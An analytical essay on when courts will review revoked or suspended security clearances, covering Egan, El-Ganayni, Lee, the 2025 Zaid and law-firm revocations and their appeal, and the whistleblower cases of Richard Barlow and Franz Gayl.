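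Wellerstein argues that Granholm vacated the decision because the commission broke its rules, and that this did not vindicate Oppenheimer, since she left the findings on his character largely alone. He thinks she could hardly have done otherwise, because calling those findings baseless would imply that lying to security officers is acceptable, and dismissing Oppenheimer's associations would limit the department in future cases. He also believes the commission would probably have revoked the clearance even if it had followed its own procedures.

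This reading is fair on whether Oppenheimer deserved a clearance, but it gives too little weight to Granholm's finding about motive. She concluded that the commission's leaders had wanted to "discredit" Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy, and wrote that such motives must have no place in the vetting process. The commission could have pursued the same aim while following every procedural rule. If it had given Garrison the files, not monitored his telephone calls and heard his argument, it could still have cited Oppenheimer's lie to Pash to justify the result.

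## When courts will examine a revoked clearance: El-Ganayni and Zaid

Oppenheimer did not take his case to court. Anyone suing over a revoked clearance today must first persuade a judge to consider the complaint, because of a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a Navy worker with a criminal record. Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, a physicist who lost his clearance after criticising the FBI, lost his case in 2010 because of that decision. Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, won a preliminary ruling in December 2025, and the government has appealed.

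### What Egan decided

Thomas Egan worked at a Navy facility in Washington State that refitted Trident submarines. The job required a clearance, which the Navy denied him because he had been convicted of assault and of possessing a gun as a felon. The Navy let him respond and offer evidence of good character, upheld its decision, and then removed him from the job. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the board, in reviewing the dismissal, could also decide whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance.

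In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a security clearance. The majority said the president's power to control secrets comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief and does not depend on a grant from Congress. They also thought outsiders would judge clearances badly, because the job requires predicting what a person might do under pressure, and someone with no experience of protecting secrets cannot say how much risk is acceptable. The board's standard of proof was also unsuitable, because the board asked whether the evidence more likely than not supported the agency, while an agency may refuse a clearance over a much smaller doubt.

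Egan had raised no constitutional claim, and the Court called the question before it narrow. The board could still check that the agency had denied the clearance, that the job needed one, and that the agency had followed its procedures. The government's brief in *Egan* conceded that the board could reject a decision if the employee had not received the notice, reasons and chance to respond that agency rules guaranteed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted that brief in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). The *Egan* majority also wrote that courts hold back in this area "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

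### The opening in Webster v. Doe

Less than four months later, the Court decided a case about a dismissal from the CIA. The employee, who sued as John Doe, had told a security officer in 1982 that he was gay. The director dismissed Doe under a statute that allowed the director to fire any employee when he considered it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States".

The justices held that Doe could not ask a court to decide whether his dismissal was advisable, because the statute left that to the director's judgment. But he could argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. A law that barred courts from hearing constitutional claims would itself raise a serious constitutional question, so the Court would not read a statute that way unless Congress had clearly said so. The government warned that such lawsuits would expose CIA secrets, and the Court answered that trial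 judges could control what each side had to disclose.

*Webster v. Doe*, decided the same year as *Egan*, gave clearance holders some hope because it allowed a constitutional claim against an intelligence agency. But Doe challenged a dismissal, and the director's discretion to dismiss employees came from an Act of Congress. If the power over clearances comes from the Constitution, there may be no statute that a court could interpret as allowing such claims.

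Intelligence employees can still win challenges to their dismissals. In July 2026, according to the newsletter Executive Functions, a divided Fourth Circuit panel held that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had violated the due process rights of 19 career officers fired for working on diversity programmes. The government has asked the full court to review the ruling, which Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* describes as requiring the agencies to let the officers appeal.

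### El-Ganayni's free-speech claim

El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born American citizen, worked for nearly two decades at the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh, which designs reactors for Navy ships. He also served as an imam to prisoners, and he publicly criticised American foreign policy and the FBI's treatment of Muslims. In 2007 officials interviewed him and, by his account, asked about his religion, politics and public statements rather than about any mishandling of secrets. The Energy Department then suspended his clearance.

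The department said it had information raising substantial doubt about El-Ganayni's eligibility. In 2008 a senior official ended the administrative process before any hearing and revoked his clearance, certifying that the usual procedures would endanger national security. El-Ganayni lost his job and never saw the evidence. He sued, claiming that the department had punished him for his speech and discriminated against him because of his religion and national origin.

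In *El-Ganayni v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2010), the Third Circuit first held that *Egan* did not stop it from hearing constitutional claims. It then asked what El-Ganayni would have to prove. The usual test comes from *Mt. Healthy*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a teacher, Doyle, whose school declined to renew his contract. He had told a radio station about a dress code for teachers, which was protected speech, but he had also made obscene gestures at pupils. Under the test, the employee must show that protected speech was a substantial factor in the decision. The employer can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without the speech, which is known as the same-decision test. In Doyle's case, a judge could look at the gestures and decide whether the school would have let him go for those alone.

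To decide whether the department would have revoked El-Ganayni's clearance without his speech, a judge would have to read the department's file and ask whether it justified revocation, which would be a review of the merits. This test would also put the burden of proof on the government, although the clearance rules resolve every doubt against the individual. In Egan, the Supreme Court had refused to put that burden on the government when a board reviewed the decision. The Third Circuit therefore concluded that the court could hear El-Ganayni's free-speech claim but that he could not win it, and it upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit. His discrimination claim failed for the same reason, and his due process claim failed because nobody has a right to a clearance.

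The argument's weak point is that the court applied the same-decision test, which is a defence, before the department had to present any evidence. A judge might have let El-Ganayni try to prove motive from emails and testimony, then left the government to choose between explaining its decision and losing. The court would answer that Egan forbids forcing that choice, because the government could avoid losing only by defending its security judgement to a judge.

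The Third Circuit said that it could hear such claims but that this one must fail, so later courts and litigants have used the case for opposite purposes. The judge in *Jenner & Block v. DOJ* (2025) relied on it to hold that courts may hear constitutional claims about the revocation process. The Justice Department's lawyers quote the later passage, where the Third Circuit wrote that review "would inevitably involve scrutiny of the merits".

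The known facts fit a justified revocation as well as one meant to punish El-Ganayni for his speech. The inquiry came after his criticism, and no independent body reviewed the evidence. Nobody outside the government knows whether there was a real breach or how the department treated others with similar files.

### Rulings on either side of the line

Appeals courts have since had to decide whether a given complaint challenges the merits of a clearance decision or something else. Many of the important cases come from the D.C. Circuit, which hears appeals from the federal trial court in Washington.

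| Case | What the plaintiff challenged | Would the court examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Greenberg* (D.C. Circuit, 1993) | Questions on a clearance form about drug use and mental health | Yes, but the plaintiffs lost |
| *Becerra v. Dalton* (Fourth Circuit, 1996) | The Navy's decision to open the investigation | No |
| *Hill v. White* (Eleventh Circuit, 2003) | The first stages of a clearance inquiry | No |
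| *Rattigan v. Holder* (D.C. Circuit, 2012) | Colleagues' reports to the security office | Only if they knowingly gave false information |
| *Foote v. Moniz* (D.C. Circuit, 2014) | Loss of a certificate for work with nuclear materials, as race discrimination | No |

*Rattigan* matters most to people who report misconduct, since a hostile manager can start a clearance inquiry without deciding its result. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that *Egan* protects the judgement of trained security staff, which employees who pass on information do not exercise. But it allowed claims only over reports that the employee making them knew to be false, because it did not want to discourage honest reports. A manager who reports a real breach out of spite is therefore not liable under this rule. Rattigan, an FBI employee, lost in 2015 because he could not show that his colleagues had known their reports were false.

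In *Lee v. Garland* (2024) the D.C. Circuit held that courts cannot hear even constitutional challenges to the basis of an individual clearance decision, a question it had left open for years. Lee had worked for the FBI for ten years when he failed two polygraph tests and the Justice Department revoked his clearance. He claimed that the results were a pretext and that the real reasons were his race, his national origin and his statements to the media. The court refused to examine his constitutional or statutory claims. It reasoned that the Constitution gives clearance decisions to the executive, and that judges have no workable standard for assessing qualities such as loyalty and discretion. It added that Congress might be able to restrict the executive's discretion, and that claims that do not challenge the basis of an individual decision could still go ahead.

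The Fifth Circuit applied Egan in favour of a private company the same year. An employee of the defence contractor Raytheon had reported suspected fraud on Navy work and said the company had monitored and dismissed him for it. Federal statutes forbid contractors to retaliate against employees for such reports. Raytheon answered that the Navy had withdrawn his access over security violations and that he could not do the job without it. The court would not examine the dismissal claim, because it could not call Raytheon's explanation a pretext without questioning the Navy's decision. Egan seemed to leave room for claims under statutes that protect employees, but these statutes do not specifically mention clearances.

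On 23 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit applied the rule to a delayed clearance. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that a former Homeland Security employee blamed the delay on retaliation for his complaints of disability discrimination. The trial court had concluded that it had no power over the case. The Seventh Circuit held that Egan barred the claim but called the bar "nonjurisdictional". In general, a judge must dismiss a case for lack of jurisdiction even if neither side raises the point, while the government can forfeit a nonjurisdictional defence by failing to raise it. The distinction is unlikely to help plaintiffs, since the government nearly always raises Egan.

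### The revocations of 2025

At the start of his second term, President Trump issued an order to revoke the clearances of about fifty former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter in 2020 about emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. He accused them of using their standing to influence an election. In April 2025 he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had said the 2020 election was secure. Trump accused him of abusing his post to suppress conservative views.

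A memorandum of 22 March 2025 declared that it was "no longer in the national interest" for a list of people, including Mark Zaid, to see classified information. According to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), the list also included Joe Biden and members of his family, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, Liz Cheney, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James.

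Zaid had held a clearance for more than two decades and represented intelligence officers, soldiers and whistleblowers. In 2019 he represented the person whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to his first impeachment. Trump showed Zaid's photograph at a rally, called him a "sleazeball" and later said Zaid should be sued, "maybe for treason". In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the 6 January attack on the Capitol. Four days later a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance. The Director of National Intelligence announced the revocation on social media in March, before the memorandum appeared, and later agreed in an interview that the revocations had been "fun".

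After the memorandum, agencies cut off Zaid's access to classified information, including documents he had filed for current clients. He received no statement of reasons and no chance to reply.

Trump also issued orders against the law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Among other measures, the orders suspended staff members' clearances while agencies reviewed them. Four federal judges blocked the orders in May and June 2025.

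### Why the district court heard Zaid's case

Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Zaid on 23 December 2025. He accepted that no court could review a security official's judgement about whether Zaid was trustworthy, but he heard the case because no official had made that judgement. The government conceded that the agencies had not followed their usual process. The memorandum did not mention national security and instead cited the "national interest", which Ali regarded as broader and vaguer. Zaid was asking for the assessment that other people get, and a judge could rule on that request without predicting how Zaid might handle secrets.

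Ali took this distinction from *Greenberg*, where Judge Raymond Randolph had separated a clearance decision from the methods used to reach it. Randolph wrote that even a president with unlimited power to choose who sees secrets could not search employees at random without warrants to help him choose. Ali thought *Lee* did not change this, because the plaintiff there had gone through an individual assessment and was challenging its result.

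Ali found on the evidence so far that Zaid's work for whistleblowers and other clients opposed to the government was the "sole reason" for the revocation. He cited Trump's insults, the timing and the orders against law firms issued within days of the memorandum. The government suggested that Trump might have acted to protect classified information, but Ali found this not credible because nothing in the memorandum supported it. Since there was only one reason on record, he did not have to decide whether a second would have been enough, the question on which El-Ganayni's claim had failed.

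He thought Zaid was likely to win two further claims. The first was that the government had damaged his career and reputation without due process, partly through a press release that accused the people on the list of having "abused public trust for political purposes". The second was that it had deprived Zaid's clients of their chosen lawyer. One client could not have him present for the classified part of an interview with a congressional committee.

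Ali's order applied only to Zaid. It barred the agencies from using the March memorandum against him but left them free to suspend or revoke his clearance for other reasons through the ordinary process. In January the government said it would obey the order while it appealed, but Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reports that the government left open revoking his clearance again on new grounds.

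### The government's case for presidential discretion

The Justice Department has made the same argument in two sets of appeals. Woodward and Kambli (2026) defend the law-firm orders in *Brief for Appellants*, and they also signed the government's brief against Zaid. They argue that under the Constitution the president controls classified information, agencies exercise that control on his behalf, and nobody has a right to a clearance. They conclude that the president needs no approval from an agency's examiners, whose authority comes from his.

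Woodward and Kambli then argue that a constitutional claim is no different. Lee alleged pretext and retaliation for protected speech, as the law firms do, and the D.C. Circuit would not examine either allegation. The two also argue that the firms cannot avoid *Egan* by calling their complaint one about process, because a judge cannot find a process inadequate without deciding how much checking the risk required. If criticising the method were enough, almost any plaintiff could rewrite a complaint about the result as one about the method. Woodward and Kambli read *Greenberg* narrowly, as a case about questions that employees might face in future. Those employees still had their clearances and were not asking a judge to restore any.

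Woodward and Kambli argue that the judges in the law-firm cases overruled the president's decision, whatever the judges said about process. A plaintiff denied a fair procedure would normally be given one, but the judges restored the clearances, and in three of the four cases told the government to stop reviewing them. Woodward and Kambli also dispute that a blanket order is special. They say that somebody has to weigh the risk whether an order covers one person or a whole firm, and that the president did so here.

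In Zaid's case the government also treated the memorandum itself as an individual assessment and claimed that it superseded the ordinary rules. Ali answered that the memorandum told agencies to act "consistent with existing law", which included the ordinary rules. The Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026) reports that the government called Ali's injunction an "extraordinary order" that overrode the president on national security.

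Kambli defended the full consequences of this position at the appeal hearing on 14 May 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer with a Republican client. Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* reports that Kambli agreed no court could review it, and named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the remedies. According to Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, he gave the same answer about revocations based on race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. His answers are consistent, because an exception for especially bad motives would require judges to examine motives. They also mean that a clearance holder extorted by the president could seek a remedy only from Congress or the voters.

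### The appeal

The government appealed on 6 January 2026. The same three D.C. Circuit judges later heard Zaid's case and the law firms' cases on the same day. The Justice Department had told the court on 2 March that it would drop the law-firm appeals, but it changed its mind and the court let it continue.

Lowell, Hayes-Deats and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee Mark S. Zaid*, argue that the government no longer disputes the finding that nobody assessed Zaid individually. At the hearing, Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan asked what distinguished Zaid's case from those that courts had refused to hear. Abbe Lowell, Zaid's lawyer, answered that an agency normally examines a person first and may then take the matter to the president, but here the president had decided first and told the agencies to carry it out. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before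 DC Circuit* reports that Judge Neomi Rao also questioned him at length on whether courts could hear the case. Paul Clement, arguing for the law firms, mocked the idea that Trump had weighed all 13 adjudicative guidelines for every employee. He pointed out that the suspensions covered people about to serve as military reserve officers, according to The Texas Lawbook.

On its page *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute, one of the groups supporting Zaid in the appeal, lists the case as argued and awaiting decision. The panel seems not to have ruled by early October 2026.

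### Whether motive can be separated from merits

Judges can examine motives in other disputes where the government invokes national security. In September 2026 Judge Timothy Kelly temporarily restored the White House press passes of CNN, MS NOW and Politico. Trump had said he was banning them because of two years of unfair coverage, and the outlets' lawyer said national security first came up days later. NPR's *Judge orders Trump administration to restore journalists' access to White House* (2026) reports that Kelly doubted national security was the "actual motivation".

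Courts have also examined a claim by Anthropic, an AI developer, that the Pentagon blacklisted it for its views on AI safety. The company had refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found the Pentagon's reasons reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim by 2 to 1. A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had found unlawful retaliation in a parallel designation under another law. Both courts were willing to consider the Pentagon's motive. Neither had to predict whether a particular person would betray secrets, which is the judgment Egan bars judges from making.

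A court can examine the motive for revoking a clearance without judging the merits only when the government has given no security reason, as in Zaid's case. Once an official records a reason, the same-decision test requires someone to judge how good it is, so the court can't decide the question of motive without also judging the merits. If the White House had asked a security officer to write a page about Zaid's contacts with foreign journalists before revoking his clearance, Trump's insults, the timing and perhaps the real reason would have been the same, but under *Lee* a court would probably have refused to look at any of it.

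Ali's distinction is therefore better described as one between decisions made with and without an individual assessment. It gives a president who wants to punish a critic an incentive to go through the assessment process first, so it is a weak protection against retaliation. It still has some value, because an official has to sign the assessment and may refuse, and the person learns the charge and can answer it. The protection is weaker still if an agency head can cancel the hearing, as one did in El-Ganayni's case.

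The government's point about remedies has some force against the law-firm rulings, since orders to stop reviewing clearances go beyond requiring a fair procedure. It has less force against Ali's ruling, which left the ordinary process open. The government's best objection is that Ali defers less to the president than to the president's own examiners. *Egan* rested on both the expertise of security staff and the president's constitutional authority, and the Court didn't have to choose between them when the Navy denied a submarine worker a clearance. In Zaid's case, the argument from expertise favours Zaid, since no expert looked at his file, but the argument from authority favours the president, unless the Constitution limits how he may use that power, as *Greenberg* suggests. If the appeals court follows *Greenberg*, a president will need to have someone assess a critic before revoking the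 critic's clearance.

Either outcome would change little for most employees. Ruth Adler, the imaginary engineer who reported falsified pump tests, had emailed a restricted spreadsheet home. If her laboratory revoked her clearance and cited the email, she would be in Lee's position rather than Zaid's, and proof that nine colleagues had done the same would not get her a hearing in court. She could not use *Rattigan* either, because the report about her was true. Her better chance would be to complain of retaliation to an inspector general, a route Congress has provided outside the courts.

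## Two Pentagon employees suspended after warnings: Richard Barlow and Franz Gayl

Employees who cannot take a clearance dispute to court can complain to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that protects government whistleblowers. Two Pentagon civilians, Richard Barlow and Franz Gayl, did so about twenty years apart. Barlow warned in 1989 that officials were misleading Congress about Pakistan's nuclear programme. Gayl reported in 2007 that the Marine Corps had been slow to send blast-resistant vehicles to Iraq. The Pentagon suspended both men's clearances and later restored them. Gayl kept his job, but Barlow had lost his by the time investigators cleared him.

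### Barlow and Pakistan's bomb

In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which barred aid and arms sales to Pakistan unless the president certified that the country had no nuclear explosive device. President Reagan had a strong reason to certify, because the United States was supplying Afghan fighters through Pakistan. Barlow, then a CIA analyst, tracked Pakistan's attempts to buy nuclear technology in America.

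Bruggink, the claims court judge who investigated the case for the Senate, describes what followed in detail in his 2002 report, *Barlow v. United States*. In July 1987 Barlow openly contradicted General David Einsel, the intelligence community's senior officer on proliferation, during a top-secret congressional briefing. Barlow's superior, Charles Burke, agreed that the general's statement was wrong and thought the error was not accidental. At the trial the government did not try to defend the statement.

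Barlow joined the Pentagon's Office of Non-Proliferation Policy on probation in January 1989, recommended by Gerald Brubaker, a senior colleague. The CIA at first blocked his access to some intelligence, which he blamed on the quarrel with Einsel, but his new director and a senior CIA official got the block lifted within weeks. That spring he wrote a paper for Defense Secretary Richard Cheney, concluding that Pakistan intended to use its American F-16 fighters to deliver nuclear weapons. Cheney received a rewritten version. On 11 July the administration formally proposed to sell Pakistan more F-16s.

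In April Barlow's director rated his work better than fully successful and recommended him for a promotion, which he got. Brubaker opposed the promotion. In his notes of a meeting that month, he complained that Barlow left assignments unfinished, debated endlessly and had "an agenda", and added "can release within 1 year". When the director retired on 1 May, Brubaker became Barlow's boss.

| Date in 1989 | Event |
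|---|---|
| 12 July | A CIA officer, Barlow's former supervisor, briefs a House subcommittee on Pakistan |
| 13 or 14 July | After hearing a State Department lawyer describe the briefing, Barlow tells Brubaker of his doubts about it. Brubaker lets him call the CIA |
| About 19 July | Barlow says he will speak to two committee staff members. Brubaker orders him not to |
| 25 July | Brubaker checks, for the first time, whether Barlow has been reading the intelligence files |
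| 2 or 3 August | Barlow tells his superiors that Pentagon testimony about the F-16s was false |
| 3 August | Brubaker records his reasons for dismissing Barlow, including the conversation of 19 July |
| 4 August | Brubaker hands Barlow a dismissal notice that cites only his performance |
| 8 August | The Pentagon's security office suspends Barlow's clearance |

The security office told Barlow that it had "credible information" about his ability to protect secrets. This consisted of Brubaker's memo of 3 August and a telephone call from the Defense Intelligence Agency, in which the caller said that Barlow had read a large amount of classified material after learning of his dismissal. Brubaker had earlier faulted Barlow for reading too little.

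Neither item held up. The Defense Investigative Service opened an inquiry in September, and Brubaker told its investigators that Barlow was loyal and that he was not worried about Barlow passing intelligence to unauthorised people. The investigators also found that Barlow had done the reading before he received the notice. In March 1990 the service recommended restoring his clearance, and the Pentagon did so at the Top Secret level. In his 2002 report, Bruggink mentioned only that Barlow's clearances were "eventually restored", but in an earlier ruling in the case he recorded that Barlow never regained access to compartmented intelligence, the more tightly restricted material that his old post required.

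Barlow had resigned from the post on 26 August 1989, the day the dismissal would have taken effect. He accepted temporary assignments at the Pentagon, went on unpaid leave in January 1990 and left the department in February 1992.

### Inspectors general who disagreed

The Defense Department's inspector general reported in August 1991 that Barlow's July conversations with Brubaker were protected disclosures, and that the suspension and planned dismissal were unfavourable actions under the Whistleblower Protection Act. But he concluded that Brubaker would have acted the same way if Barlow had said nothing, and that the security office had suspended the clearance for legitimate, unrelated reasons. The finding about the clearance is hard to reconcile with the security office's own grounds, since the only security concern in Brubaker's memo was those same conversations.

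That December the CIA's inspector general concluded that neither Einsel, in his March 1989 testimony, nor the officer who gave the July briefing had misled Congress. He found that the officers had withheld information only until they had permission to release it. Sherman Funk, the State Department's inspector general, found no direct evidence that anyone had broken the law. But he wrote to Senator Jeff Bingaman in July 1992 that Barlow's allegations were credible and his life was "a shambles" because he had voiced unpopular views within the system.

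Bingaman pressed for a new investigation, and the three inspectors general produced a joint report in November 1993. It again found no reprisal, although it said that factors missing from the dismissal notice had "clearly played a substantial role". Funk had objected to the draft because he thought its findings did not support its conclusions. He withdrew his approval in December.

Two senators then asked Congress's auditing agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check the joint report. GAO's *Inspectors General* (1997) found that the report and its files did not fully support the conclusions that there had been no reprisal and that the notice was legally sufficient. It did not find that the Pentagon had retaliated. Funk told the auditors he had also objected that the conclusions put too little emphasis on how suspending the clearance might have affected Barlow.

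### Barlow's claim for compensation

In 1998 senators introduced a private bill to compensate Barlow, and the Senate asked the claims court whether the government owed him anything in law or fairness. The request expressly covered his clearance, but Judge Bruggink cited *Egan* and refused to consider the suspension. He added that two reliable sources had raised legitimate concerns. One concern was the reading Barlow had supposedly done after his notice, although Bruggink's own statement of the facts included the investigators' finding that Barlow had done it earlier.

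After a trial on the remaining claims, Bruggink decided that Barlow had made no protected disclosure, because he could not reasonably have believed that the CIA officer had lied. This finding is the strongest part of the judge's report. People who attended the briefing had told Barlow otherwise before he went back to Brubaker. Barlow's account had also changed. In 1989 he wrote that he had "absolutely no knowledge" of what happened at the briefing, but at trial he claimed to have had no doubt that the CIA had given false testimony.

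Bruggink also thought Barlow would have lost the job anyway, finding that well before the briefing Brubaker already had "unalterable plans" to dismiss him. That finding goes further than the evidence. In his April notes, Brubaker also raised the possibility of a transfer and suggested delaying Barlow's promotion as an "incentive to straighten up", which would have made no sense if he had already decided to dismiss him. Victor Rostow, the senior official who approved the dismissal, did not recall anyone considering it before 19 July. Brubaker told investigators in 1991 that Barlow's remarks "may have been one of the things that precipitated it". He called the neglected reading the last straw, but later conceded that it had not affected Barlow's performance.

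However, Brubaker let Barlow help the CIA write further answers for the subcommittee, and approved Barlow's additions on the day he wrote the memo. A manager who wanted to keep the truth from Congress would hardly have done that. Brubaker also tried to find Barlow another job. It seems most likely that Brubaker already wanted Barlow gone and that the July argument determined when. Bruggink could not question Brubaker about this, because Brubaker had died in April 2001. Bruggink also could not read the transcript of the briefing, because the directors of the CIA and the National Security Agency had invoked the state secrets privilege.

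Bruggink advised Congress that any payment would be a "gratuity", meaning a gift rather than payment of a debt. Congress could still have paid Barlow, but there seems to be no public record that it did.

### Gayl and the armoured vehicles

In 2007 Franz Gayl, a civilian science and technology adviser to the Marine Corps, reported that the Corps had failed to promptly provide troops in Iraq with Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs), while roadside bombs were killing them in lighter vehicles. His lawyers at the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group, maintain that he acted at the direction of the top American field general in Iraq, who had been trying to get MRAPs for well over a year. According to Marine Corps Times' *MRAP whistleblower scores victories in settlement with Marine Corps* (2014), the Corps said that its commandant, General Michael Hagee, had judged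 Humvees with extra armour the quickest way to protect marines.

In a December 2008 report on the vehicle requests, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Defense Department had known about the danger from mines and roadside bombs, and about vehicles built to withstand them, years before the insurgency in Iraq began. It had not bought any of the vehicles. Marine officials had also stopped work on a commander's urgent request of February 2005 without seeking money for it. These findings support Gayl's complaint about the delay, but they do not settle whether Hagee's choice was unreasonable, since armoured Humvees were already in production.

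According to a release from Gayl's lawyers published by Common Dreams (2014), from 2007 onwards he faced a reprimand, several suspensions, a criminal investigation, the removal of duties and threats to dismiss him for poor performance. In the autumn of 2010 the Marine Corps took away his Top Secret clearance over alleged security violations. The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon whistleblower Franz Gayl is reinstated* reports that the Corps then tried twice to stop his pay. The second attempt came in September 2011, when it proposed to suspend him indefinitely without pay from 13 October. In the Government Accountability Project's *Marine Corps About-Faces on Security Clearance*, his lawyers called this an effort to starve him out before anyone had decided whether he should keep his clearance.

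### How the Office of Special Counsel intervened

On 7 October 2011 the Office of Special Counsel asked the Merit Systems Protection Board to halt Gayl's unpaid suspension for 45 days so that the office could investigate, and it announced the request the next day (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2011). Its head, Carolyn Lerner, had not yet decided whether Gayl was right. She described the request to Lee (2011, *Two whistleblowers get 45-day stay after OSC intervention*) as "Give us some time to investigate."

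Under *Egan*, the board could not decide whether Gayl deserved his clearance. But a suspension without pay is an employment action, so the board could pause it without ruling on his clearance, and it granted the stay.

On 7 November the Navy's central adjudication office told Gayl that he was again eligible for a clearance, but criticised him for "disregard for direction from your supervisor" and for failing to follow security procedures. Brigadier General Michael Rocco, who ran the division where Gayl worked, cancelled the unpaid suspension. The case had been open for about a year, but the adjudicators decided it within four weeks of the stay. Outside attention probably hurried them, though they may have been close to a decision already.

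Gayl and the Corps went into mediation, also through the Office of Special Counsel, and settled in September 2014, more than seven years after he first raised the alarm, according to POGO's *Settlement Finally Brings Justice to Marine Corps Whistleblower*. The settlement protected his job and salary until he retired and gave him a commendation. He also joined a new team drafting Marine Corps policy on whistleblowers' rights. His lawyer, Tom Devine, told the Center for Public Integrity (2014) that no agency had ever appointed a whistleblower to such a role. Because the case was settled, nobody ruled on whether the Corps had retaliated.

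### The four questions

No inquiry established that Barlow committed a breach. The security office acted because of what he might tell Congress and what he had read with a valid clearance. His threat to tell Congress was a fair cause for concern, since the agency that produces intelligence can control who else receives it, even inside the government. Barlow argued that Congress had already heard the information. The officials who restored Gayl's eligibility also rebuked him, so his breach was at least partly real, but they evidently did not think it serious enough to exclude him.

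There is little evidence on whether Barlow and Gayl were treated the same as others. Bruggink did not compare Barlow with anyone else who had argued about what Congress could be told, and there seems to be no public comparison of Gayl with other marines or civilians who broke the same rules.

The dates are stronger evidence of retaliation in Barlow's case. Complaints about his work came before his warning, but the security complaint came 20 days after the argument of 19 July. Gayl lost his clearance about three years after he spoke out, which makes retaliation harder to infer. His lawyers' list of earlier actions partly fills that gap, though his managers may have had other disputes with him during those years.

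Leon Kniaz, who suspended Barlow, was the Pentagon's director of personnel and security for the defence secretary's staff, not one of Barlow's managers. But he relied on a manager's memo, and he later testified that the security allegations were unsubstantiated. Nobody independent reviewed the suspension before it took effect. Gayl's case went to a central Navy office rather than his own division, and an outside agency intervened before he lost his pay.

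The same-decision test can have different results for Barlow's dismissal and his clearance. Brubaker might have dismissed him without the July argument, but without it the memo would have contained no security concern, and Kniaz would have had only a mistaken telephone call to act on. Bruggink's best reply is that an office normally ends the access of someone who is about to leave. That would explain the 4 August order to give up access to intelligence on Pakistan, but a routine departure does not require a letter questioning someone's ability to protect secrets.

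### What a suspended employee could do in 1989 and in 2010

GAO's *Security Clearances* (1992) examined how the Defense, Energy and State departments had handled clearance cases in 1989, the year of Barlow's suspension.

| | 1989 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for a suspension | No general Pentagon requirement | The Pentagon had promised in 1992 to require letters where national security allowed |
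| Time limit | None at the Pentagon | None in Clinton's 1995 order |
| Appeal procedure | Only after a denial or revocation | Only after a denial or revocation |
| Office of Special Counsel | By Barlow's account, told his lawyer it would not take the case | Obtained a stay of Gayl's unpaid suspension and mediated a settlement |

The written rules on suspension had improved only slightly in twenty years, but the Office of Special Counsel had become more willing to act. According to Barlow, an official there told his lawyer, Beth Slavet, that neither the office nor the merit board would handle a case that was highly classified and involved a suspended clearance, so he never filed a formal complaint. Gayl's clearance was also suspended, but the office got around this by challenging his loss of pay. It also helped that truck armour, the subject of Gayl's case, could be discussed more freely than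 intelligence about a foreign bomb, the subject of Barlow's. Barlow was also on probation and resigned before his dismissal took effect. A presidential directive prohibited retaliatory clearance decisions in 2012, too late to affect either suspension.

### Why suspension is more useful than revocation for retaliation

An agency that revokes a clearance must give reasons and may have to defend them on appeal. In fiscal 1989, the Army's appeal office reversed 21 of the 68 decisions appealed to it. Suspending a clearance is much less risky for an official, who does not have to find that the person did anything wrong. Kniaz needed only a memo and a telephone call to suspend Barlow, and seven months passed before anyone established that neither justified the suspension.

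A suspension can also go on indefinitely. GAO found that in fiscal 1990, Army, Navy and Air Force commanders left about 11,500 people suspended without ever sending their cases to a central office for a decision. These made up about 70 percent of the clearance cases it counted in the three services. Most of these people then left the service. Commanders could therefore cut off someone's access without ever having to justify it to an adjudicator. The figures do not measure retaliation, and GAO's examples include a man with financial problems and another involved with drugs.

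Even cases that moved forward took a long time. In a sample of 26 Air Force cases, only one person received a letter proposing revocation within three months, and 23 waited more than six. Three State Department suspensions lasted between 33 and 50 months. Years later, a State Department communications officer wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2005) that he had been without a clearance, an assignment or duties since February 2003, after 29 years in government without a security violation. This is his own account, but the length of his case is within the range that the auditors found.

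Employees cannot sue over a delayed clearance either. In its 2026 case, the Seventh Circuit treated a year's delay that ended in a withdrawn job offer as equivalent to a denial, according to HCAMag's *Court blocks federal employee's retaliation claim over stalled security clearance*.

A suspended person loses access to the files that might clear them. Barlow could not return to the reading room to prove when he had read the documents, so he depended on investigators to establish it. He did not learn that Brubaker had cited the July conversation until October 1989, when his requests under the Freedom of Information and Privacy Acts produced the memo. By then he had resigned from the post. He also had trouble finding other work, because Kniaz told prospective employers that his clearance was suspended. Bruggink held that this was not blacklisting, since what Kniaz said was true.

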